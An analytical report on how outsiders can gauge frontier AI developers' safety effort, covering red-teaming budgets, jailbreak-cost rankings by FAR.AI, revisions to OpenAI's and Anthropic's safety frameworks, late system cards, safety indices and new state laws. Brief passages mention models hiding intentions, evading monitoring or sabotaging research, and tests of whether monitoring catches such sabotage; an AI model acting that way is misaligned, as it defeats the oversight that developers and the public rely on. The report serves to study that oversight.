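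An official assessment can also be narrow. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested what OpenAI's o1 model could do in certain subjects, and called their findings preliminary and a partial assessment at one point in time (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Even a thorough assessment of cyber capabilities would not show whether a model hides its intentions. METR argues that checking whether models have learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

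Delaying a release also doesn't protect against what a model does inside the company. When METR projected the capabilities of future OpenAI models, it initially assumed that OpenAI might have been using models as capable as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max internally about 60 days before release. If that was right, OpenAI's staff could have been using such a model for six weeks before METR received its first checkpoint. For dangers that begin with internal use, the relevant testing period ends when the developer's staff start using the model for their work, but OpenAI's system cards for o3 and GPT-5.6 are organized around public release.

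## Estimating spending on red teaming and safety work

Tester-days measure only part of the effort that goes into testing a release. A red-teaming budget would also cover computing, specialists' fees and the cost of writing new tests, and an observer could track that one figure from year to year. But no frontier developer appears to publish its red-teaming budget, so anyone who claims that a developer has cut it is relying on a leak or an indirect estimate.

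### What the 2026 filings disclose

Anthropic's share listing was the best chance so far for outsiders to see a safety budget. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed on 26 October, covered results up to June, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the main figures. Revenue from July to September was $16,956 million. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. It had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

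None of these figures is a safety budget. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense, but not how much of it went to safety research. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic's growth slowed and its costs jumped in the third quarter. The missing figure matters more in such a quarter, because managers might be expected to look for savings.

Securities filings are also written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. After a close reading, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, a safety figure in such a filing might be too low, since a company selling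 shares has a reason to understate its safety spending. The same company would have a reason to overstate it in a letter to a regulator.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance stockholders' interests against those of people the company's conduct affects and against the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This offers some assurance that the board will consider safety, but it does not set an amount the company must spend on safety work.

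Cash is unlikely to limit Anthropic's safety spending. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic expected to sell 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise about $59 billion at the midpoint, before fees. Computing power is scarcer. Anthropic disclosed that short-term computing costs it significantly more than computing bought under multi-year contracts, yet it bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in one quarter. A safety team at such a company may have a large budget but still wait weeks for computing power.

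OpenAI's listing is further off, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in October that it was likely to come in 2027. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 nevertheless reached the public through the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, close to half of which OpenAI paid to Microsoft. Audited accounts would normally be grade 1 evidence, but the public has only journalists' reports of these, so the figures deserve a little less trust. The headline totals don't show safety spending separately either.

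OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes one quantity whose cost an outsider can estimate, the 700,000 A100-equivalent hours spent searching for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1 to $2 an hour, the search would cost between $0.7 million and $1.4 million, at most about 0.004% of OpenAI's costs in 2025. The search was only one part of the testing, so the total cost of testing must be higher, but an outsider can't tell whether it is ten or a thousand times higher.

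### Choosing a denominator

Even if a developer published its safety budget, the figure would mean little unless compared with another, such as revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue grew more than twelvefold in a year, to $1,382 million in 2025. A safety budget that grew tenfold over the same period would have fallen by nearly a fifth as a share of revenue.

The figures in this table are invented.

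| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming spending | $30 million | $60 million | Doubles |
| Models released | 4 | 12 | Triples |
| Spending per release | $7.5 million | $5 million | Falls by a third |
| All research spending | $1 billion | $4 billion | Quadruples |
| Red teaming as a share of research | 3% | 1.5% | Halves |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had doubled its spending on red teaming, even though it was spending less per model on average. But the average may mislead too. If all four releases in the first year were major models, each got $7.5 million. If the second year's $60 million covered four major models at $12 million each and eight small updates at $1.5 million each, spending on each major model rose by 60%.

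Spending per release is more useful for judging whether testers examined each model properly, and the share of research spending for judging a company's priorities. Total costs make a poor denominator because they change for reasons unrelated to research. Anthropic's operating costs rose from about $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, so a constant safety budget would have fallen by about 40% as a share of costs, partly because of the charge for matching donations. An observer should choose the denominator before seeing the figures, as with the definition of a safety departure.

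### What the stand-ins miss

Without a budget, observers have to estimate spending from things they can count. The most obvious is safety headcount, which they can multiply by an assumed salary. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of about 30 people at OpenAI covered only those working on AGI safety. Goldman notes that other staff worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models, and that researchers concerned with AGI had produced some of the most effective ways to stop current models from writing malware or racist text. Counting only AGI safety staff therefore leaves out people who test today's products, while a broader count includes work that the company would have paid for anyway to satisfy its customers. Headcount also leaves out computing. If a team spends four dollars on computing for every dollar of pay, an estimate based on salaries covers only a fifth of its budget.

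Job adverts show whom a company wants to hire. A team that has just lost eight people will post more of them than a team that has kept everyone, so a rise in adverts may be a sign of departures. California law requires most employers to include a pay range, which helps estimate salaries. The range usually excludes shares, though, which can be worth more than the salary at these companies.

The share of a developer's papers that concern safety depends on how much it publishes on other topics. If it publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others one year, and 20 safety papers and 20 others the next, the safety share rises from 20% to 50%, but the company may just have started keeping its commercial research secret. Red teaming is also less likely than other safety work to lead to a paper, because it would be dangerous to publish a working method for getting a model to help with a bioweapon.

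The number of outside testers is a little closer to red teaming, but a count treats someone who spent an afternoon on a model the same as someone who spent a month. Their work may also cost the developer very little. For example, taxpayers bear much of the cost when AISI, a government body, tests a model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Two such people with good access might find more problems than 50 contractors with a day each, yet add little to either the count or the budget. Pay data would help distinguish short engagements from long ones, since a developer has to offer a biologist more for three months than for an hour, but contracts with testers are often confidential.

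Bug bounties are rewards for outsiders who report faults. The total paid counts as spending, but it falls when there are fewer faults to find or when the rewards are too small to attract outsiders. The maximum reward a company advertises counts as spending only once somebody wins it.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing

Computing time pledged to safety seems a better stand-in for spending because computing time is scarce, but the best-known pledge shows that this measure may reveal little. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

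The team lasted about ten months. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it, but he gave no figure for the team's computing. A few days later Fortune reported, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the 20% pledged and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. The pledge is grade 2 evidence, Leike's complaint grade 3 and the Fortune report grade 4. Together they make it likely that the team got much less than it expected.

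It is harder to say whether OpenAI had broken the promise before it dissolved the team. Ten months in, it could have delivered very little and still planned to catch up by 2027, although turning down the team's requests is hard to reconcile with that plan. The 20% also applied to a fixed amount of computing, so if OpenAI's computing grew tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would be 2% of the total at the end. A promise of a set number of computing hours each quarter would have been easier to check, because the team could have said publicly in October 2023 whether it had received the first quarter's hours.

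### Measures borrowed from research on automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI is automating AI research and how that affects progress and human oversight. Some of these measures could help estimate safety budgets, though that was not their purpose.

The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight a developer's research needs and how much it achieves. Both differ from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff and tools that the developer has available. A company may have the capacity and not use it, because reviews take time and money, so a safety budget measures capacity at best.

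For example, suppose that 1,200 pieces of AI-written code need human review each week and staff review 1,000 of them, leaving a gap of 200. A year later, the company has doubled its spending and staff review 2,000 pieces a week. But the AI now writes more code, so 5,000 pieces need review and the gap has grown to 3,000.

Researcher headcount is one way to track capacity. Chan and colleagues suggest breaking it down by team and seniority, leaving out people who build products on top of existing models, and recording salaries or computing budgets as rough measures of each researcher's performance. For safety spending, computing budgets may matter more than headcount. Two teams of 20 are not equally well funded if one has ten times the computing, although a team that trains large models will always need more.

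Their measure of how a developer divides its computing has seven categories, none of which is safety: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal use of models, and service to customers. Red teaming would probably count as evaluation, along with tests of how well a model writes code, and much safety research would fall under experimentation. A developer could therefore publish the whole breakdown without revealing what share went to safety.

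Software would track how researchers spend their time by classifying what is on their screens. The company would report the average share of time that staff spend on each activity, including reviewing AI-generated work. This is one of the few measures that would show people carrying out oversight. But the software would record an hour of careful reading and an hour of scrolling the same way, and staff may reasonably object to being tracked.

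Another measure, the capital share, is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing. A rising share could mean that machines are replacing researchers. It could also mean that computing has become more expensive, as it did under Anthropic's short-term contracts. If Anthropic used some of that computing for research, its capital share would have risen even without any automation.

Chan and colleagues recommend that outsiders start with headcount and the distribution of computing. Professional profiles give some idea of headcount. Estimates of how computing is distributed rely on how much money a company spends, so they miss details such as the amount used for safety work. The other measures need the company's cooperation. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some measures confidentially, including the distribution of computing and the capital share, possibly as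 industry-wide totals. Companies might accept totals more readily, but these could hide a single developer's cuts.

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures are lagging indicators, which record automation only after it has happened. This is less of a drawback here, because a drop in the hours staff spend on review may still come well before a failure, even though it follows the decision to automate.

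### When AI does the testing

Automation can make a falling budget as misleading as a shorter testing window. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten contractors cost $2 million a year and together try 100,000 prompts. The company replaces them with an automated search that costs $500,000 a year and tries 50 million. Spending falls by three-quarters, but each dollar buys 2,000 times as many attempts.

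Oversight of AI research could become cheaper in the same way. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave extensive logs and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human staff would not tolerate. Automated tools may also catch errors that people miss, and more capable models may make fewer errors.

However, automation also adds to the work that needs checking. AI systems produce code and experiments faster than people do, and their mistakes may be harder to notice. Staff who no longer write the code may lose the knowledge they need to review it. Chan and colleagues add that researchers could spend the time they save on making models more capable, which would further increase the need for oversight.

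Anthropic may be close to this situation. According to Rijo, the company warned investors in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress attributable to AI. To defend its testing budget on efficiency grounds, a company in that position would need to show how much cheaper each test has become and how much more there is to test. If tests cost a fifth as much but the amount of work to check grows tenfold, the company has to double its budget to keep the same coverage, and a flat budget would cut coverage in half.

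### Measuring what the money buys

Another approach is to measure how well the finished safeguards work instead of estimating the budget. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, did this for four models in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks them by how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or cyberattacks.

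FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to get harmful information in every subject tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone.

FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence. It gives no spending figures, so its results can't show how much protection a given amount of money provides. The results do show that a company's wealth doesn't reliably predict the strength of its safeguards, since Gemini comes from Google, one of the richest companies in the world. FAR.AI argues that the weaker developers could close the gap, because every weakness it found is of a known type that other developers already defend against. If so, the low scores reflect what those developers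 chose to spend money and effort on, which is what observers of budgets want to know.

Here too, a good score is weaker evidence than a bad one. FAR.AI calls its ranking a floor, and its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. AISI's experts found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but OpenAI says it fixed them before the public release, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's result.

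The estimates also help interpret bug bounties. Suppose a company offers $10,000 for a universal jailbreak and pays nothing all year. If finding one costs $14,000, outsiders have little financial reason to look, so the lack of payouts is weak evidence that the model is secure. If finding one costs $58, somebody should have claimed the money within days, so the lack of payouts is stronger evidence.

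FAR.AI's ranking covers only misuse by people. A model could refuse every request about explosives and still pursue goals of its own, which is the danger in the later stages of the Longterm Wiki's cascade. Chan and colleagues describe a test that could cover that danger, in which a developer instructs a model to sabotage research in a controlled setting and records the percentage of attempts that its monitoring catches. This would test whether spending on monitoring achieves anything, but a realistic version has to copy the company's own systems, and companies with good results are the most likely to publish.

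Results like FAR.AI's also arrive later than a budget cut would. A developer might cut its red team in January and release the affected model in June, so an outsider who knew the budget would have five months' more warning. An observer who wants to use jailbreak costs as an early sign has to compare successive models. If the cost falls from $14,000 for one model to $500 for the next, the developer's safeguards may have weakened, or attackers' tools may have improved. Running the new attacks on the old model would help show which. If the old model now breaks for $500 as well, the tools have probably improved. If the old model still costs far more to break, the developer has released a model that is easier to break than the last one, regardless of how much it spent on testing.

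## Reading safety policies, safety reports and legal disclosures

A developer that intends to test less may first rewrite its safety framework. These frameworks are public and dated, so an outsider can compare the old rules with the new ones. A framework records what a company has promised, which may differ from what it does, but an outsider can still see that a promise was removed and when.

### Comparing two versions line by line

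To compare two versions of a policy, a reader matches each clause in the old text with its successor and marks the change as stricter, looser, neutral or unclear. Thresholds matter most, so the reader checks which abilities trigger extra precautions and whether a vague adjective has replaced a number. Verbs matter too, because a company that says it "may" pause, rather than "will", has promised almost nothing. The reader also notes who makes the final decision and whether any clause lets the company relax its rules if a rival does.

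Software that counts verbs would miss much of this. A policy that replaces "we will pause training" with "we will publish a report" contains as many promises as before, but the new one is easier for the company to keep.

Some companies make the comparison easier. Anthropic's online version log (2026) includes marked-up copies of several small revisions, but none of the complete rewrite of February 2026, where a reader would need one most.

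### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The previous version rated risks as low, medium, high or critical, and the new one keeps only the top two levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

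Some of the changes made the rules stricter. OpenAI began to track AI self-improvement as a separate category and added a report on safeguards to its existing report on capabilities. A model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, or if it has sped up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months, which OpenAI calls the lagging indicator.

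Other changes made them looser. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list for further research. Fortune (2025) describes the change on persuasion as replacing mandatory testing with voluntary consideration. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by an outside critic, points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own initiative. The critic concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

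Under the best-known change, OpenAI "could adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's announcement lists much the same conditions. Outsiders could check the last three of these fairly easily, so the clause is less permissive than headlines implied.

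A less noticed passage has no such conditions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. It considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", which depends on what other companies have already released and how well they have protected it. A rival's weak safeguards can therefore influence an ordinary launch decision without any public acknowledgement. OpenAI's leadership can also reject the group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

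OpenAI gave four reasons for the revision: stronger models would need more planning, more frequent releases required tests that could keep up, more companies were building frontier models, and the field had gained experience. The second reason bears directly on testing windows. Under the new framework, every covered model gets automated tests, while slower work, such as red teaming by human experts, happens periodically or when the advisory group wants more evidence. This may be efficient, but OpenAI was also acknowledging that the pace of its releases had influenced how it tests.

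### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's changes went further. The table compares version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will pause training if a model needs stronger security than it has in place | It will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safety measures that it has yet to match | Looser |
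| Rivals | A footnote says it might lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones | The introduction says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone | Looser |
| AI research | Thresholds for automating an entry-level researcher and for dramatically faster progress | The second threshold remains; a new one covers models with opportunities for serious sabotage | Unclear |
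| Security staff | Expects 5–10% of employees to work on security or related tasks | No figure | Looser |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, who inform the board and the trust | The same two, but the board and the trust must approve if rivals' risks play a major role in the argument | Stricter |
| Reporting | Summaries of its assessments when it deploys a model | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases | Stricter |

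The pause clause matters more than the others, so adding up the last column would be a mistake. Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to stop training in a defined situation, whatever other companies did. Under version 3.0, the commitment to delay depends partly on what Anthropic believes about its rivals, and the company admits it will often lack the information to be sure.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. The second reason was that the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic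 cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, calls the highest standard for protecting a model's files "currently not possible".

The policy also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful will lose the ability to do useful safety research. This may be true, but a developer could use it to justify almost any relaxation of its safety policy. Anthropic partly guards against that by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

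Outsiders disagreed about the revision. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, judges in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The two views are compatible. If Anthropic was never going to pause alone, the old promise gave false reassurance, and people who took a job there because of it had a fair complaint.

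Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 134 days, from version 3.0 in February to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Some of the later changes made the rules stricter, and a reader who compared only version 3.0 with its predecessor would have missed them. In April, for example, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

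### Whether the changes followed evidence or rivals

Barkett and colleagues proposed a test that can now be tried on these revisions. A change suggests learning if it follows new safety information, and drift if it follows rivals' moves.

Anthropic's rewrite, Version 3.0, fits both descriptions. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new version took effect, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold. Anthropic may have learned that it was a poor measure, or may have removed a threshold that its next model was about to cross. The new sabotage threshold makes the second explanation less likely, since it applies to models with only "moderate capacity" for independent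 action and so could take effect earlier.

On the other hand, the exception for rivals moved from a footnote into the main argument of the policy, and Barkett and colleagues treat such entrenchment as a sign of drift. No rival's move preceded the change, however. Anthropic loosened its rules because it expected competitors to behave badly, and it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Comparing dates cannot show such an expectation, so the test needs a category for changes that anticipate a rival's move.

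An earlier, smaller change shows how hard it can be to code a revision as looser or stricter. In 2024 Anthropic itself disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, on the safety grounds that tight deadlines led to rushed and poorer tests. Doubling an interval after missing it by about 3% looks like drift, and a reader who coded only the direction of the change would mark it as looser. However, the extra time may have allowed testers to do better work.

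The test is hard to apply to OpenAI's April 2025 revision, because the company named neither a particular safety finding nor a particular rival's release as the reason. The Decoder notes that the revision came shortly after reports of shortened testing, but the Financial Times story was only four days old, and OpenAI had probably been working on the document for much longer. OpenAI also credits rivals with some of the stricter parts. Its capability and safeguard reports parallel Anthropic's, and Meta's published framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. So a change that follows a rival's move isn't always a sign of drift.

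The clearest example of learning came in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two developments as grounds for stronger safeguards. One was a security incident in July involving the company's models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The evidence came before the revision, as it should when a company is learning, but the revision also followed a failure, so it is a lagging indicator.

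OpenAI also promised in the 2025 text to "halt further development" at Critical cyber capability until it had specified adequate safeguards, and Astra tested that promise. On 18 August, the day OpenAI published its preliminary evidence, Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing some reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks. On 1 September, in *OpenAI's Path to Astra*, the company rated the model Critical and set out the safeguards it required. Pausing some training is less than halting development, but the promise may not have applied until OpenAI had reached a firm conclusion, and by then it had specified the safeguards. To judge whether OpenAI kept its promise, an outsider would need to know when it first had good evidence and what training continued after that.

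OpenAI's next proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, used weaker verbs. The company wrote that developers "should" have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, an "aspirational north star". By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced them. An observer who coded only the September text would have underestimated what OpenAI did next.

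### Late, thin and missing system cards

Developers promise disclosure in their frameworks, and much of it should appear in system cards. When a developer publishes a card late or not at all, the public uses the model before anyone outside the company can read about its tests. The table lists five cases, with dates from the companies' own announcements and documents (grade 2).

| Model or product | Released | Safety document | Delay |
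|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Sabotage risk report, 10 February 2026 | 5 days |

Some of these delays are more serious than others. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on time. Five days later, it published an additional report on whether the model might sabotage its users or developers, which it had promised to write without setting a deadline.

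The length of a delay depends on what counts as a release. Google described the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, and OpenAI at first offered deep research only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Counting from general availability would shorten both delays. It would also reward a company for calling a model "experimental" when anyone can use it, so the date of first public access is the better starting point.

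OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and *Particle.news' OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* records the criticism that followed. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In the framework it published the next day, OpenAI promises public results for "major deployments", and it decides which deployments are major. The omission was therefore consistent with its rules, but an observer should still record it, because a company under pressure could classify more of its models as minor.

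When a card is published late, the dates of the tests matter more than the date of the card, because they show whether the company was only late with the paperwork or let the public use the model before it had finished checking for dangers. Developers seldom date individual tests, so it is usually impossible to tell which happened.

Readers can judge whether a model card is thin by checking whether it identifies the version that staff tested, the outside testers who had access and for how long, and any tests that appeared in the previous card but not in this one. Length is a poor measure. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro drew complaints because it ran to only six pages, but a card ten times as long can omit the same facts.

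Fixed deadlines can make lateness easier to spot, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has two. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, which outsiders can check. It must also publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant additional risks. Outsiders can't check whether it meets this second deadline, because they don't know when Anthropic made the determination.

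Five cases are too few to show that late cards predict failures. xAI had the longest delay, and its later model Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. This fits the idea that a company careless about reports is also careless about safeguards, but xAI is only one company, and people noticed its late card partly because they already distrusted xAI.

### What outside graders found

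Two groups have already done much of this reading. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a reader who disagrees can see exactly where.

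Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. This is the most useful figure in the study because at least one developer has already committed to each of the practices behind it, which weakens the objection that the standard is unrealistic. The gap between the combined best practice and the median company was widest in governance, where they scored 75% and 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

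No company scored even 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't easily tell when a company starts accepting more risk. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow every company to become less careful without falling behind the others. Some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. The test proposed by Barkett and colleagues can't be applied when a company gives no reason for a change.

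The study has its own weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored only the presence of a commitment, not its quality, and that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. They also took their ideal from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues, and Campos co-wrote the study. A grader with a different ideal might have ranked the companies differently.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, covers more than frameworks. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each area from A to F, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

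Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 points out of 4.3), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some cited competitors as a reason. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Four developers making similar changes is better evidence of competitive pressure than any single revision, although they may also have read the same research or copied each other's legal approach.

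OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing the 2.30 boundary for a C+ by 0.02 points. If the six areas count equally and all seven reviewers graded each one, raising three of the 42 grades by a single step, such as from C to C+, would have restored the old grade. An observer should therefore follow the scores and ignore changes this small.

### Whether a grade measures safety or disclosure

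Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that the index relies largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, supplemented by a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed the survey, and the other four companies did not. Those five took the top five places. If completing the survey were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126.

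One possible explanation is that companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer questions about it. Answering also helps a company's score directly, because taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators and reviewers can give credit only for practices they know about. Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points, so the survey could easily have determined which of them came fifth.

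Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and most of the others also depend on documents. Only a few, such as scores on standard safety benchmarks, measure how models behave. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* says the index's scores do not certify how safe a model is in use and are more useful as a guide to a supplier's governance. The Future of Life Institute itself warns that companies' stated commitments do not reliably show what they do.

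Anthropic's results over time support this caution. It scored 2.64 in the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* and 2.66 a year later. In between, it dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, which the 2026 edition recommended restoring. Improvements elsewhere may have offset the loss, and the index's indicators changed slightly, but someone who followed only the overall score would have missed the dropped commitment.

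Still, the grades probably carry some information about safety. FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, which don't depend on what a company publishes, rank Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in an order compatible with the index's. This agreement suggests that more open companies tend to have stronger safeguards, though the comparison covers only four companies and one kind of danger.

Readers therefore need to check why a company's grade fell before treating the fall as a warning. If the company has stopped answering surveys or publishing results, outsiders know less than before, which is a reason for concern but doesn't show that safety work has declined. The fall is stronger evidence of a decline when the company has published as much as usual and reviewers found fewer tests or weaker rules.

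### What the law makes public

Until recently, all of these disclosures were voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models used internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The Act also requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release, so a delay like Grok 4's could now break the law. The report must include how far outside evaluators were involved.

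A million-dollar fine is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone won't deter a company of that size. It may even encourage vaguer promises, because a developer can't violate a promise that it "may" pause, and its lawyers will point this out when they review the next draft. After a law like this takes effect, a switch from "will" to "may" could reflect legal caution as much as a change in safety work.

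A company's legally binding commitments may also be in a different document from its best-known safety policy. Anthropic handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Readers who compare only versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy could miss a change to the compliance framework, which is the one a regulator can enforce.

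New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. Incident reports are lagging indicators, but faster reports would help test leading indicators, because an observer could see sooner whether a warning came true.

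Illinois goes furthest, because its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Until those audits begin, no state law requires an independent check on whether a company follows its published framework. As a legally required disclosure, the framework is grade 1 evidence of what the company has promised, but for now it is no better than grade 2 evidence of what the company does.

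Developers of general-purpose models that pose large-scale risks have had legal duties in the European Union since August 2025. Those that sign the Code of Practice have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, so the office may know a good deal that the public doesn't. Outside observers benefit only if the office publishes what it learns or visibly acts on it.

The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, could produce results soonest. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so companies will choose auditors before the scope of the audits is settled. The accord may change the most at SpaceX's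 xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

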